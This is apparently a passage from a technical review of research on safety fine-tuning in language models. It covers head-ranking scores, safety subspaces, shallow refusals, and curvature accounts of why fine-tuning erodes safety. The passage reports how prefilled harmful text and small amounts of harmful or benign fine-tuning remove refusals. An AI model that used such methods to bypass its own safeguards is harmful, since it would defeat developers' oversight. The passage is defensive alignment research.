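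Most of Qwen's lost ability was in mathematics. Training the highest-scoring quarter of heads cut its GSM8K score from 91.0 to 36.2, but its MMLU score only from 68.6 to 65.7. Cai and colleagues' examples from models with all heads trained suggest that some mathematical skill remained. One model gave a correct answer without working, and another refused to calculate a babysitter's pay. Skipping the working also led to wrong answers, so the loss was real, but part of it may have been a change in how the model responded.

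Cai and colleagues' conclusion that the damage comes from a small group of heads is also doubtful. On Llama, training each quarter of the heads separately, from highest to lowest score, lowered ability by 10.1, 8.8, 7.4 and 4.8 points, with no sharp break after the first quarter. Training the highest-scoring three-quarters together lowered it by only 8.3 points, but adding the last quarter, supposedly the safest, brought the loss to 29.3. Training all the heads at once did far more damage than would be expected from the scores.

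Qwen shows a similarly puzzling pattern, in which training any of the three higher-scoring quarters of its heads left the GSM8K score between 29.9 and 36.2. Training a random quarter left it at 71.4, even though about three-fourths of those heads should come from the same three groups. The collapse must depend on more than the number of high-scoring heads trained.

### What the correlations rest on

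The main statistical evidence for CAST is a correlation between the average score of a group of heads and

cost ratio = ability lost / safety gained

The correlation was 0.95 for Llama, 0.73 for Qwen and 0.95 for Mistral. Each figure is calculated from only four points, one for each quarter of the heads. If two quantities are unrelated and normally distributed, a correlation over four points is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, so chance alone would give 0.73 or more in 13.5% of cases and 0.95 or more in 2.5%. Three high positive correlations are better evidence than any one of them, but they don't establish how closely damage follows the score.

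Qwen's correlation depends largely on the lowest-scoring quarter, where the ratio of damage to safety gain was 0.15. In the other three quarters, from the highest-scoring down, it was 1.10, 1.25 and 1.01. Using this ratio also assumes that damage grows in proportion to the safety gain. This assumption matters most for Mistral, where the safety gain ranged from 12.6 to 21.0 points.

The ranking was sensitive to the calibration data too. With 100 MMLU questions instead of 500, the pattern held on Llama but nearly disappeared on Qwen. Training Qwen's highest-scoring quarter now gave an ability score of 73.9, compared with 74.7 for the lowest-scoring quarter, and a safety score almost nine points higher. The difference in ability had shrunk from 18 points to less than one, though Cai and colleagues describe the method as robust to using fewer questions.

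Replacing MMLU with 100 GSM8K problems changed the order completely. On Llama, the lowest-scoring quarter became the worst to train, with ability at 54.7, compared with 62.1 for the next quarter up. Cai and colleagues suggest that switching off one head rarely breaks a chain of reasoning because other heads can compensate, so the sensitivity term underrates heads that matter for mathematics.

They also tested each part of the score separately. O alone had correlations with the cost ratio of 0.96, 0.62 and 0.77 for Llama, Qwen and Mistral, while S alone had 0.99, 0.46 and 0.73. They conclude that the combination is necessary, since it did better on Qwen and Mistral and was much more consistent at predicting damage to MMLU. But a developer mainly needs to know which heads to train, and for that purpose the gradient term did almost as well by itself:

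| Lowest quarter according to | Llama: ability | Llama: safety | Qwen: ability | Qwen: safety | Mistral: ability | Mistral: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined score, C | 61.34 | 92.62 | 73.29 | 81.50 | 32.54 | 65.14 |
| Gradient conflict, O | 60.48 | 94.50 | 73.84 | 76.35 | 33.06 | 68.03 |
| Sensitivity, S | 60.15 | 94.07 | 53.62 | 80.10 | 32.55 | 65.14 |

Ranking heads by sensitivity alone failed badly on Qwen. Its Mistral result may be a reporting error, because it is within 0.01 of the combined score's result on every test, even though the two rankings would be unlikely to pick the same heads.

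The gradient-only groups also show that an average cosine near zero did not mean a group was safe to train. Converting the average O back into cosines gives −0.14, −0.02, 0.04 and 0.18 for Qwen's four groups. Training the two middle groups left ability at 54.8 and 52.7, about as bad as training the group with the most conflict. Only the heads whose gradients agreed were safe to train. Noise may have pulled the cosines towards zero, and the MMLU gradient may have missed conflict with mathematics, but either way a developer relying on these scores would have been misled.

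The projection results are another reason to doubt that conflict with MMLU caused the collapse in mathematics. Cai and colleagues trained Qwen's highest-scoring quarter with PCGrad, using MMLU as the ability to protect. Average ability was 55.7, hardly better than the 54.8 without PCGrad, and GSM8K was still only 39.4. A gradient from single-letter MMLU answers probably contains little information about how to write out a calculation.

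### Looking for a subspace that serves only safety

Ranking heads assumes that they are useful units of analysis. Ponkshe and colleagues looked instead for a subspace, a set of directions within the weight matrices, that serves only safety. If such a subspace existed, a developer could protect safety by preventing later training from changing the weights in those directions.

They studied five Llama and Qwen models. For each weight matrix, they subtracted the base model's weights from the aligned model's. They then found the most prominent directions of the difference using singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into perpendicular directions ordered by size. They also fine-tuned the aligned models separately on mathematics problems and on harmful answers.

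Ponkshe and colleagues deleted these alignment directions from a mixed update, and also ran the reverse experiment, keeping only the part of each fine-tuning update that lay along them. Their controls were random selections from the full set of directions and directions taken from a random matrix. The alignment directions and the controls captured about the same share of each update, as in the deletion experiment, so by this measure harmful training didn't favour the alignment directions.

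The part of the update along the alignment directions did have more effect on behaviour. The table gives the results of keeping a quarter of the directions, as a share of the change that the whole update produced. The control is the random selection from the full set.

| Model | Mathematics: alignment directions | Mathematics: random directions | Harmfulness: alignment directions | Harmfulness: random directions |
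|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35% | 13% | 39% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 43% | 21% | 46% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27% | 18% | 35% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 14% | 32% | 17% |
| Llama-2-7B | 40% | 30% | 36% | 10% |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions amplify useful and harmful learning equally, so they must be directions in which the model is generally easy to change. Results from the two smallest models support this. In the three larger ones, the alignment directions amplified harmfulness more than mathematics, so they may be partly specific to safety. This evidence is weak, because the larger Qwen models gained little from the mathematics training and rounding accuracy to the nearest percentage point can change these shares considerably.

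Their second test compares the subspaces of two updates directly. For each update, they take the fewest directions that account for a chosen share of its squared length. If the columns of Q_V and Q_W are these directions, k_V and k_W in number, then

overlap = (sum of the squared entries of Q_Vᵀ Q_W) / min(k_V, k_W)

Overlap is 1 if one subspace contains the other and 0 if they are perpendicular. For random subspaces in d dimensions, it averages max(k_V, k_W)/d, which can be high. For example, two planes in three-dimensional space that meet at right angles have an overlap of 0.5, which is below the average of 0.67 for random planes.

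Every pair of updates overlapped more than expected by chance, and the mathematics and harmful updates overlapped most. If safety had its own subspace, the alignment and harmful updates should have overlapped most, since they push the same behaviour in opposite directions. The strong overlap between the mathematics and harmful updates could be partly because both started from the same aligned weights. A second set of experiments is harder to explain that way. When Ponkshe and colleagues replaced general alignment with training on safe answers alone, the safety update overlapped most with the mathematics update, and much less with the harmful one.

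They found the same pattern in a small Llama model aligned with DPO. They also tested ten layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B individually, and none cleanly separated safety from learning. Their experiments cover only linear subspaces. They accept that a particular model can have a direction in its activations that strongly controls refusal, but they object to the stronger claim that safety occupies a stable subspace that a developer can edit without affecting anything else.

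### Whether the two results conflict

CAST requires only that safety training do less damage through some heads than through others, which can be true even if there is no separate safety subspace. Such a subspace would have to contain directions that matter for safety and hardly matter for anything else. Safety training through even the lowest-scoring quarter of heads lowered each model's ability by 3 to 5 points.

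In the two-block example, block 1 has a cosine of −0.6 and block 2 has 0.6, so CAST's gradient term favours training block 2. The overlap measure ignores sign: for single directions it is the squared cosine, which is 0.36 in both blocks. Block 2 is the better place to train because safety and capability require similar changes there, not because they are separate.

The same seems to be true of the real heads. In the quarter with the least gradient conflict, the average cosine was 0.34 for Llama, 0.18 for Qwen and 0.32 for Mistral. In the heads that were safest to train, the refusal and MMLU gradients tended to point in similar directions, which fits well with the finding that safety shares its directions with general learning. Neither study measured subspace overlap within CAST's groups, so the match is indirect.

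The results conflict more on whether safety has a fixed location. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested methods that identify the weights or neurons most important to safety. They applied each method to ten sets of harmful prompts and measured overlap as the number of components selected for all ten sets divided by the number selected for at least one. Three scoring rules gave overlaps of 0.28 to 0.72, and a method based on LoRA weights gave only 0.01 on Mistral.

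Li, Su and colleagues call these overlaps low to moderate, because a fixed safety region should give 1. But ten random selections of 1% of the weights would share almost nothing. One rule gave an overlap of 0.29 at that threshold, which suggests that some of the selected weights stay the same across datasets while others change. When they removed the 2% of weights most important for ordinary prompts, the overlap fell to 0.18, so the weights that every dataset identified were more likely than the others to matter for ordinary use as well.

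The refusal training with LoRA by Mou and colleagues could be a counterexample, but their comparison covers too few directions to show this. They compared the eight main directions of each weight change with the eight main directions of the original matrix. In the most similar matrices, the largest cosine was usually below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full-weight training. With 4,096 dimensions, as in Llama-3.1-8B, random directions would give a largest cosine of about 0.04, so LoRA came close to avoiding the original eight. More than 4,000 other directions could also support useful abilities, and the comparison doesn't show whether the safety update overlaps with those.

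The choice of coordinates also affects where conflict appears. In block 2, the gradients (3, 1) and (1, 3) have the same sign in both weights, so each weight contributes 3 to the inner product and neither shows conflict. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the contributions become 8 and −2. The total is still 6, but one direction now shows conflict that a ranking of individual weights would have missed.

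*Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won and colleagues, 2026) shows that freezing part of a network can preserve safety better when its weights are expressed along different axes. The researchers recorded the activations entering each weight matrix while a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B processed harmful prompts and refusals, and used the main directions of those activations as new axes. They then froze the coefficients with the largest safety gradients and fine-tuned the rest on another task. They measured safety as an average score over four kinds of attack, with lower scores being safer. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 53.8. Freezing 10% of the original weights lowered the score to 34.0, and freezing 50% lowered it to 18.4. Freezing only 10% of the coefficients along the new axes lowered it to 14.7.

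This is consistent with the finding that safety has no subspace of its own. Freezing a direction can protect refusals even if the direction also supports mathematics, as long as the model can learn its new task without changing that direction.

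## Reading the score when safety training changes only the opening of a reply

Safety training can succeed by changing only the first few tokens of a reply, even when the full refusal is hundreds of tokens long. A conflict score computed from whole refusals may then mostly measure whether learning to begin a refusal interferes with capability.

### The first few tokens

A model writes a reply one token at a time, and the probabilities for each token depend on the prompt and on the reply so far. The probability of a whole reply is the product of these probabilities:

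p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Safety training can therefore make a harmful answer very unlikely by making its first token very unlikely, even if the model would still write the rest once that token was in place.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, called this shallow safety alignment and found signs of it in the chat models of the time. They paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers and compared each aligned model with its base model, which had only been pretrained. They measured the divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities at every position in the answer. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later.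 The aligned models had also learned to chat and follow instructions, so some of this divergence may be unrelated to safety.

Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its replies to the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi and colleagues then supplied refusal openings to the base models, which had no safety training, and let them continue:

| Opening supplied | Harmful replies, Llama-2-7B base | Harmful replies, Gemma-7B base |
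|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The base models had evidently learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so they needed to learn little from safety training beyond how to start one. Even after safety training, Llama-2-7B-Chat often continued a harmful answer that had already been started. It produced harmful content 42.1% of the time when the reply already contained five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when it contained 40.

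### Deeper training and protected openings

If refusals are shallow because deeper ones would damage useful abilities, training a model to refuse later in a reply should damage those abilities. Qi and colleagues tried this on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 256 harmful requests. Half the time they trained the model to refuse from the start, and half the time to break off and refuse after 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. To protect its other abilities, they also trained it on its own earlier answers to ordinary instructions.

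The rate of harmful continuations after five tokens fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and the rate after 40 tokens fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares its answers to general instructions with those of an older model, fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. Deeper refusal therefore did little harm to this model's general helpfulness as measured by AlpacaEval, but that test would probably miss a loss in, say, virology.

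They also tested whether protecting the opening alone would preserve refusals during later fine-tuning. Their method multiplies the ordinary gradient for token t by

w_t = 2σ( β_t [ log p_aligned(y_t) − log p(y_t) ] )

The weight starts at 1 and falls towards zero as the model makes the training token more likely than the aligned model did. A larger β_t makes it fall sooner. With β_t set to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 after that, the opening could change much less than the rest. Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned this way on 100 harmful examples gave harmful replies 4.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. When the models were trained on mathematics problems, the method lowered Llama's accuracy from 41.7% to 37.4% but had almost no effect on Gemma's.

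The method worked less well on newer models. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on GSM8K with 10% harmful examples mixed in. With the opening protected, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful replies to 80.0% of the requests in HarmBench, a safety benchmark. Its mathematical accuracy was 56.0%, compared with 81.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B kept their accuracy but gave harmful replies to 78.5% and 42.5% of the requests. Safety in these models may depend on more than the opening of a reply, or the constraint may have needed different settings for LoRA and mixed data.

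### Why later tokens might learn little

Several papers try to explain shallow alignment through the gradients at different positions. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue that early tokens get a stronger signal because their losses depend on shorter chains of computation and because they influence every later prediction. Neither reason is convincing for a transformer, the type of network used in these models. The loss on the hundredth token passes back through as many layers as the loss on the first. Because early tokens influence later predictions, some of a late token's gradient passes through earlier positions, but that doesn't make that gradient smaller.

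The evidence is also indirect. The paper defines the length of the gradient at each position but reports divergence from the base model instead, which fell from about 1.8 early in the reply to about 0.5 later. The paper also counts "base-favored tokens", to which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does. Any two different sets of probabilities contain such tokens, because raising one probability means lowering another, so finding them doesn't show that training was left unfinished.

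Their remedy was to penalise these tokens throughout harmful answers. It reduced harmful continuations from 90.1% to 14.8% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 85.9% to 44.3% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, without lowering MMLU scores. This is further evidence that refusal can be made deeper without losing much general knowledge, whether or not the explanation is right.

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, gives an exact result for reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own replies and a harm score judges each one. Let h_t be the expected harm of the finished reply, given its first t tokens. Then

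gradient of expected harm = Σ_t average of Cov( h_t, ∇ log p(y_t | x, y₁ … y_{t−1}) )

The derivation starts from the standard formula for this gradient, the average of harm times the gradient of the reply's log-probability. Young splits harm into its overall average plus the change in expected harm at each token. The changes before token t are already fixed when the model chooses that token, and the changes after it average to zero, so only the change at token t contributes to that token's part of the gradient. If the first k tokens determine whether a reply is harmful, every later token contributes exactly zero. Young calls the smallest such k the harm horizon.

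Suppose a model opens with "Sure" with probability s and otherwise refuses. After "Sure", the second token makes the reply harmful with probability q, so expected harm is sq. The model computes each probability from raw scores called logits. The slope of expected harm is s(1 − s)q in the logit for the first choice and sq(1 − q) in the logit for the second. With s = 0.5 and q = 0.75, these slopes are 0.19 and 0.09. If every reply that opens with "Sure" is harmful, q is 1 and the second slope is zero. The second slope also shrinks as the model learns to refuse. With s = 0.01 and q = 0.75, it is only 0.002, because the model rarely opens with "Sure".

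Young reports no experiments. A strict harm horizon must be rare, since a reply can open helpfully and then decline. The theorem doesn't cover cross-entropy on written refusals, where every token has its own loss. Young also shows that because all positions share the same weights, training the opening can change probabilities at later positions without making the model any more likely to refuse there. Divergence late in a reply is therefore not evidence of safety at that point, and Young recommends also measuring how likely the model is to return to a refusal.

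Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, do treat cross-entropy, as well as DPO. They assume that after some number of tokens the base model gives every next token in the training reply a probability above 1 − ε. When one token is nearly certain, small changes in the logits barely move the probabilities. More precisely, the matrix of slopes of the probabilities with respect to the logits has a squared size below 2ε. If C limits how strongly the logits respond to the weights, then

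length of the gradient of log p for one late token < C √(2ε) / (1 − ε)

With ε at 0.01, the limit is 0.14C. But the probabilities Lyu and colleagues measured in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B rose after the opening and settled at only around 0.5, where the limit is 2C and rules out very little. Lyu and colleagues therefore claim support only for a "soft" version of the assumption. They extend the result to many training steps, but the learning rate must shrink as the number of steps grows. This restricts how far the weights can move in total, so part of the conclusion holds because the weights move so little.

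The model's confidence in later tokens is probably only part of why the opening dominates. The repetition of stock openings may matter as much. With respect to the logits, the gradient for a token of probability p has a length between 1 − p and √2(1 − p). That length is at least about 1 for an unexpected opening token and about 0.6 for a later token with p = 0.5. If a refusal has 100 such later tokens and their gradients point in unrelated directions, the gradients add up to a length of about 6. But averaging over 200 refusals with different wording reduces this to about 0.4, while the gradients for identical openings keep their full length.

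Labunets's measurements are consistent with this. In a version of OLMo 2 with about a billion weights, refusal gradients for 60 prompts changed the activations in very few directions. The total squared size of the changes was only one to three times their squared size along the strongest direction. More varied first tokens raised this ratio. Preference data may be front-loaded too. Qi, Qiu and colleagues found in *Shallow Preference Signals* that the signal distinguishing preferred answers often lies in their early tokens. In DPO, a large enough change in the opening can then raise the preferred answer's score above the other's and shrink the weight on the whole pair, including its later tokens.

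Among these papers, only Qi and colleagues directly measured gradient length by token position, while fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful answers. The gradients were much longer for the first few tokens, and six fine-tuning steps raised the rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9%. But this experiment removed refusals, and gradients could be distributed differently when a model first learns to refuse.

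### Safety tokens

Wang, Shi and colleagues asked which tokens matter for safety, wherever they appear in the reply. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer harmful requests safely, then scored each token by its probability under that model minus its probability under the base model, averaged over all positions and replies. They called the 50 highest-scoring tokens safety tokens. The top ten include "I", "cannot" and "provide", but also "or" and a comma.

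Raising the probability of the safety tokens at every step cut the base model's harmful replies from 33.5% to 0.5%, while raising 50 random tokens had almost no effect. The test measured only harmfulness, and a model pushed towards "cannot" at every step might also have stopped answering ordinary questions. Suppressing the safety tokens raised the harmful rate only to 41.5%, but because this was done on the base model, it provides little evidence about how much the aligned model depends on them.

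Their fine-tuning method, PACT, keeps the probabilities of the safety tokens close to those of the original aligned model. On the mathematics data that had defeated the protected opening, PACT held Qwen's harmful replies on HarmBench to 29.5% with 80.9% accuracy. The importance of the 50 tokens is less clear from a step-by-step test on news classification:

| Version of the penalty | Accuracy | Harmful replies on HarmBench |
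|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 89.3% | 73.0% |
| Safety tokens only | 88.5% | 69.0% |
| Safety tokens, weighted by score | 89.2% | 51.5% |
| Also using a reference that does not see the prompt | 88.7% | 10.5% |
| Also reducing the use of that reference later in the reply | 89.1% | 13.5% |

Restricting the penalty to safety tokens lowered the harmful rate by only four points. Most of the reduction came from changing the reference, which had previously been given the same harmful requests and answers as the model being trained. Penalising every token did not reduce accuracy here, so the experiment gives little reason to think the other tokens had to be left unpenalised for the model to learn its task.

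### Recognising harm later in a reply

A model's activations may still indicate that an answer is harmful even as the model continues it. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Any-Depth Alignment* by inserting the formatting tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn partway through a reply. They call these "safety tokens", a term Wang, Shi and colleagues use differently. They trained a linear classifier on the activations at the inserted tokens, and it distinguished harmful from harmless replies with more than 99.5% accuracy across several families of models. Activations at the last token of the reply itself were less informative.

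When Gemma-2-9B's reply already contained 500 tokens of a harmful answer, the classifier caught almost every case across four sets of harmful requests. The model itself refused at most 1.3% of the time, and a version with deeper training refused between 47% and 61% of the time. Deeper training made refusals continue further into a reply, but they still depended on how much of the harmful answer was already there.

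A model trained on enough text can probably distinguish weapon instructions from a recipe without any refusal training, so the classifier's accuracy doesn't show that safety training created this information. It is more telling that inserting the formatting tokens often made the models refuse. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens of harmful text, but more than 95% of the time after 500 tokens when the researchers inserted the formatting tokens. The formatting tokens put the model back at the start of a reply, where safety training taught it to refuse. This suggests that the models detect harm throughout a reply but mostly act on it at the start.

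Training can move the point where a reply becomes harmful or safe. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that learns to assess a request before deciding how to answer. The model differs from its untrained version throughout the assessment, with the largest difference near the decision and smaller differences afterwards. This fits Young's analysis, in which the gradient depends on where that point falls and not on the number of tokens written.

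### What a low score means in a shallow model

If the opening of the reply accounts for most of the refusal gradient's length, the cosine mainly compares learning to say "I cannot" with learning, for example, to solve equations. A cosine near zero may then mean that safety training required very little change to the model. It does not show that a more thorough kind of safety would also avoid conflict with capability.

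The score is even less informative about hazardous knowledge, which remains in a model that refuses. The gradient for starting a refusal need not involve the weights that store this knowledge, so low conflict between the refusal and biology gradients is not evidence that a developer could remove a model's knowledge of virology without harming the rest of its biology knowledge.

### A score for each part of the reply

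A position-resolved score would separate these cases. It is a proposal: none of the studies above measured the angle between safety and capability gradients at different positions. The researcher would divide the refusal loss into parts, such as the first five tokens and the rest, and compute a gradient g_k for each part. Then

g_A · g_B = g₁ · g_B + g₂ · g_B + …

For each part, the researcher would report the gradient's length, its cosine with the capability gradient and its contribution to this sum. In a model with two weights and a capability gradient of (0, 1), the result might be:

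| Part of the refusal | Gradient | Length | Cosine with capability | Inner product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | (6, 0) | 6.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Later tokens | (0.3, −0.4) | 0.5 | −0.80 | −0.4 |
| Whole refusal | (6.3, −0.4) | 6.3 | −0.06 | −0.4 |

If deeper training made the later part's gradient ten times as long without changing its direction, the total would be (9, −4), and the whole-refusal cosine would fall from a harmless-looking −0.06 to −0.41.

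Later tokens in an ordinary refusal only continue what the opening began, so they are a poor guide to deeper safety. A third gradient should come from refusals that interrupt a harmful answer, like those in Qi and colleagues' deeper training. The position of the interruption also matters, since Lyu and colleagues found that a model trained to recover from harmful text at the start of a reply recovered less reliably when such text appeared after a refusal had begun. For models that reason or make an assessment before answering, the reply should be divided by where the decision falls instead of at a fixed token count. *First Token Matters* (2026) reports that the internal signal for refusal can drop around the first generated token in some reasoning models, so the start of the reasoning should also be a separate part.

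The researcher could split the capability loss in the same way, because conflict with the later steps of a calculation would be more worrying than conflict over the first words. Each part also needs its own noise correction and comparison with unrelated losses. Later tokens vary more between refusals, so estimating their average gradient will probably take more examples. The extra computation is modest, roughly one backward pass per part.

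To test the proposal, researchers could compute both kinds of score for several models, give each model the same deeper refusal training, and see which score better predicts the loss of ability. Since results on AlpacaEval and MMLU barely changed in the experiments so far, the test should include abilities close to the refused topics, such as general biology for a model that learns to refuse questions about dangerous viruses.

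## Safety losses that the score fails to predict

Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model stop refusing harmful requests even when the safety and task gradients barely conflict. SafeGrad, for example, reports a cosine of 0.02 for harmless data, which would not predict a loss of safety. But in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a version of Llama-3.1-8B on 100 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. Before fine-tuning, the model refused every request in a benchmark of harmful prompts. After about 25 updates, it gave unsafe answers to 85.7% of them.

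Batch noise may explain some of these cases, since it pulls cosines towards zero. But even a perfectly measured score can fail to predict the damage, because it depends only on the gradients at the current weights, and a loss can be flat there and climb steeply a short distance away.

### A flat point in a steep valley

Suppose the safety loss depends on a single weight, s:

L_safety = 50s²

Safety training has brought s to 0, where the safety loss, 50s², and its slope, 100s, are both 0. The cosine is undefined because the safety gradient is zero. The first-order rule predicts that a small change in s will leave the safety loss unchanged. But if training on another task then moves s by 0.1, the safety loss rises to 0.5.

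The cosine is no more useful when the model is close to the minimum but not exactly at it, which is the more realistic case. Suppose a second weight, u, affects only the task, and the task gradient with respect to (s, u) is (−1, −10). A step with η = 0.1 then increases s by 0.1 and u by 1. If s starts at −0.001, the safety gradient is (−0.1, 0) and its cosine with the task gradient is 0.10, so the two losses look slightly aligned. The first-order rule predicts that the safety loss will fall by 0.01, but it rises by 0.49. If s starts at 0.001, the cosine is −0.10 and the safety loss rises by 0.51. The sign of the score depends on which side of the minimum the model starts on, but the safety loss rises by nearly the same amount in both cases.

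The missing part is the next term in the expansion of the loss. For a weight change Δ,

change in loss ≈ g · Δ + ½ Δᵀ H Δ

where g is the gradient and H is the Hessian, a matrix whose entries give the rate at which the slope in one weight changes as another weight moves. In the example, the only non-zero entry of H is 100, and the second term gives ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5. For a single small step this term is usually minor, but it can dominate when earlier training has made g very small, or when many steps have added up to a large Δ.

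Gradient surgery also fails to prevent this loss at the first step. With s at −0.001, the inner product is positive, so SafeGrad would leave the task gradient unchanged. After the step, s is 0.099 and the safety gradient has grown to (9.9, 0), which conflicts with the task gradient. A method that recomputes the safety gradient at every step can therefore start pulling s back, but only after some safety has been lost. Even then, the cosine is only −0.10, because most of the task gradient lies along u.

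Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested the quadratic term on language models with 60 million weights. They fine-tuned each model on code, computed ½ΔᵀHΔ from the actual weight change, and compared it with the rise in loss on general text. They left out the linear term because long pretraining makes that gradient small. The formula was accurate at low fine-tuning learning rates. At higher rates, and after longer pretraining, it usually overestimated the increase, so it worked better as a rough upper limit than as a forecast.

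They also changed the curvature itself by training some models with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which favours weights where small changes in any direction do little harm. The loss of these models curved less along the fine-tuning update. When both kinds of model had learned code equally well, the loss on general text had risen by about 0.1 in the SAM model and 0.5 in the ordinary one. SAM may have changed other things too, but this is better evidence than a correlation. However, the experiment measured loss on general text, not refusals.

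### The Fisher information matrix

The Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights has 49 quintillion entries, so researchers usually estimate curvature from the Fisher information matrix. Let q be the gradient of log p(y | x) for a prompt x and an answer y that the model itself generates. Then

F = average of q qᵀ

and the curvature along a direction v of length 1 is

vᵀ F v = average of (q · v)²

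An ordinary gradient averages slopes, so positive and negative slopes can cancel. The Fisher matrix averages their squares, which can't cancel.

Suppose a model refuses with probability p and otherwise complies, and a single logit controls the choice. The slope of a response's log-probability with respect to that logit is 1 − p for a refusal and −p for compliance. Weighted by how often each response occurs, the slopes average to zero and their squares average to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99.

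If the safety loss is the divergence from an aligned reference model, its Hessian at the reference is exactly F. The gradient there is zero, which leaves

safety damage ≈ ½ Δᵀ F Δ

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) starts from this formula. For simplicity, it assumes that the aligned model already behaves exactly as its developer wants, though it states that weaker conditions are enough.

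Many experiments replace the model's own answers with fixed ones, such as written refusals. The resulting matrix, called the empirical Fisher matrix, can behave quite differently. In the one-logit example it equals (1 − p)², so it grows simply because the model refuses less often. It is 0.0001 when the model refuses 99% of the time and 0.81 when it refuses 10% of the time.

### Why updates land on the sensitive directions

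High curvature does harm only if the update has a component along the high-curvature directions. Springer and colleagues point out that a random update would barely move the model along a few sensitive directions among billions, so unrelated fine-tuning should be almost harmless.

Real updates can concentrate in the directions that most damage earlier learning. In *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers on one task and then another, and measured how much of the second task's update lay along each direction of curvature in the first task's loss. Nearly 10% of the update fell on the 0.06% of directions with the highest curvature, about 170 times the share expected of a random update. They call this adversarial alignment because the update does the kind of damage an attacker would aim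 for, even though no one intends it.

They summarise the effect in one number:

α = curvature along the update / average curvature over all directions

old-task damage ≈ ½ × α × |Δ|² × average curvature

For a random update, α averages 1, but in Peng and colleagues' experiments the alignment multiplied the damage by a factor on the order of 1,000. First-order estimates captured little of the rise in the old task's loss, and some predicted a fall. Second-order estimates matched the rise well, particularly early in the new training, though higher-order terms also contributed.

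Peng and colleagues trace the alignment to the weights learned on the old task. Similar data can't fully explain it, because it appeared even when the old task was classifying images and the new one was judging the sentiment of sentences, and when the new inputs were randomly rotated versions of the old ones.

Their proof covers deep linear networks, which multiply the input by a series of weight matrices. The gradient for a middle layer combines activations passed forward through the earlier layers with error signals passed back through the later ones. The old task's curvature in that layer depends on the same surrounding matrices. Training on the old task with the usual penalty on large weights leaves these matrices close to low-rank, meaning they transmit a few directions strongly and almost nothing else. The new task's gradient and the old task's sensitive directions therefore lie in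 the same small space, where they are likely to overlap.

For a network with at least two layers, the lower limit on α is roughly Ld/(2r), where L is the number of layers, d is their width, and r is the number of directions the old task uses, all equally strongly. With three layers of width 1,000 and ten directions, the limit is 150. A single layer has no surrounding matrices, and the limit drops to one half, so it predicts no special alignment. Experiments on linear networks showed the same jump between one layer and two.

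The proof applies only to the first step of training on new data, and only when that data is made by randomly rotating the old data. None of the networks was a safety-trained language model. The same mechanism could well steer updates from ordinary instruction data towards the directions that refusals depend on, but Peng and colleagues did not test that.

Their analysis also shows that older projection methods deal with only the forward half of the problem. Many methods in continual learning, where a network learns tasks one after another, keep each layer's update away from the old task's inputs to that layer but do not constrain the error signals. In the experiments, this approach lowered α from about 1,000 to about 100. Peng and colleagues added a matching constraint on the error signals, called backGP. On a set of images split into 20 tasks, adding backGP to one projection method cut the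 average accuracy lost on earlier tasks from 10.7 to 0.9 points and raised final accuracy from 82.9% to 90.3%, though the network learned each new task slightly less well.

These methods protect many directions in every layer. SafeGrad protects one average gradient and OGPSA protects two, so both probably leave more of the sensitive directions unprotected.

### Damage that grows as the fourth power of time

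Peng and colleagues describe updates that overlap with sensitive directions from the start. Springer and colleagues consider a model in which the task gradient initially avoids them, and argue that training will bend towards them anyway. They require three conditions:

1. A few directions contain nearly all the Fisher curvature of the safety behaviour, and the curvature along each is at least λ.
2. The initial task gradient is nearly perpendicular to these directions.
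3. The curvature of the task loss turns the task gradient towards them as training proceeds.

Let t be training time, meaning the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, and let K be the Hessian of the task loss. For very small steps, the weights have moved by

Δ ≈ −t g + ½ t² K g

where g is the initial task gradient. By the second condition, the term in t contributes almost nothing in the sensitive directions. If γ is the length of Kg's component there, the movement in those directions is about ½γt². Damage grows with the square of movement, so

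safety damage ≈ ½ λ (½ γ t²)² = λ γ² t⁴ / 8

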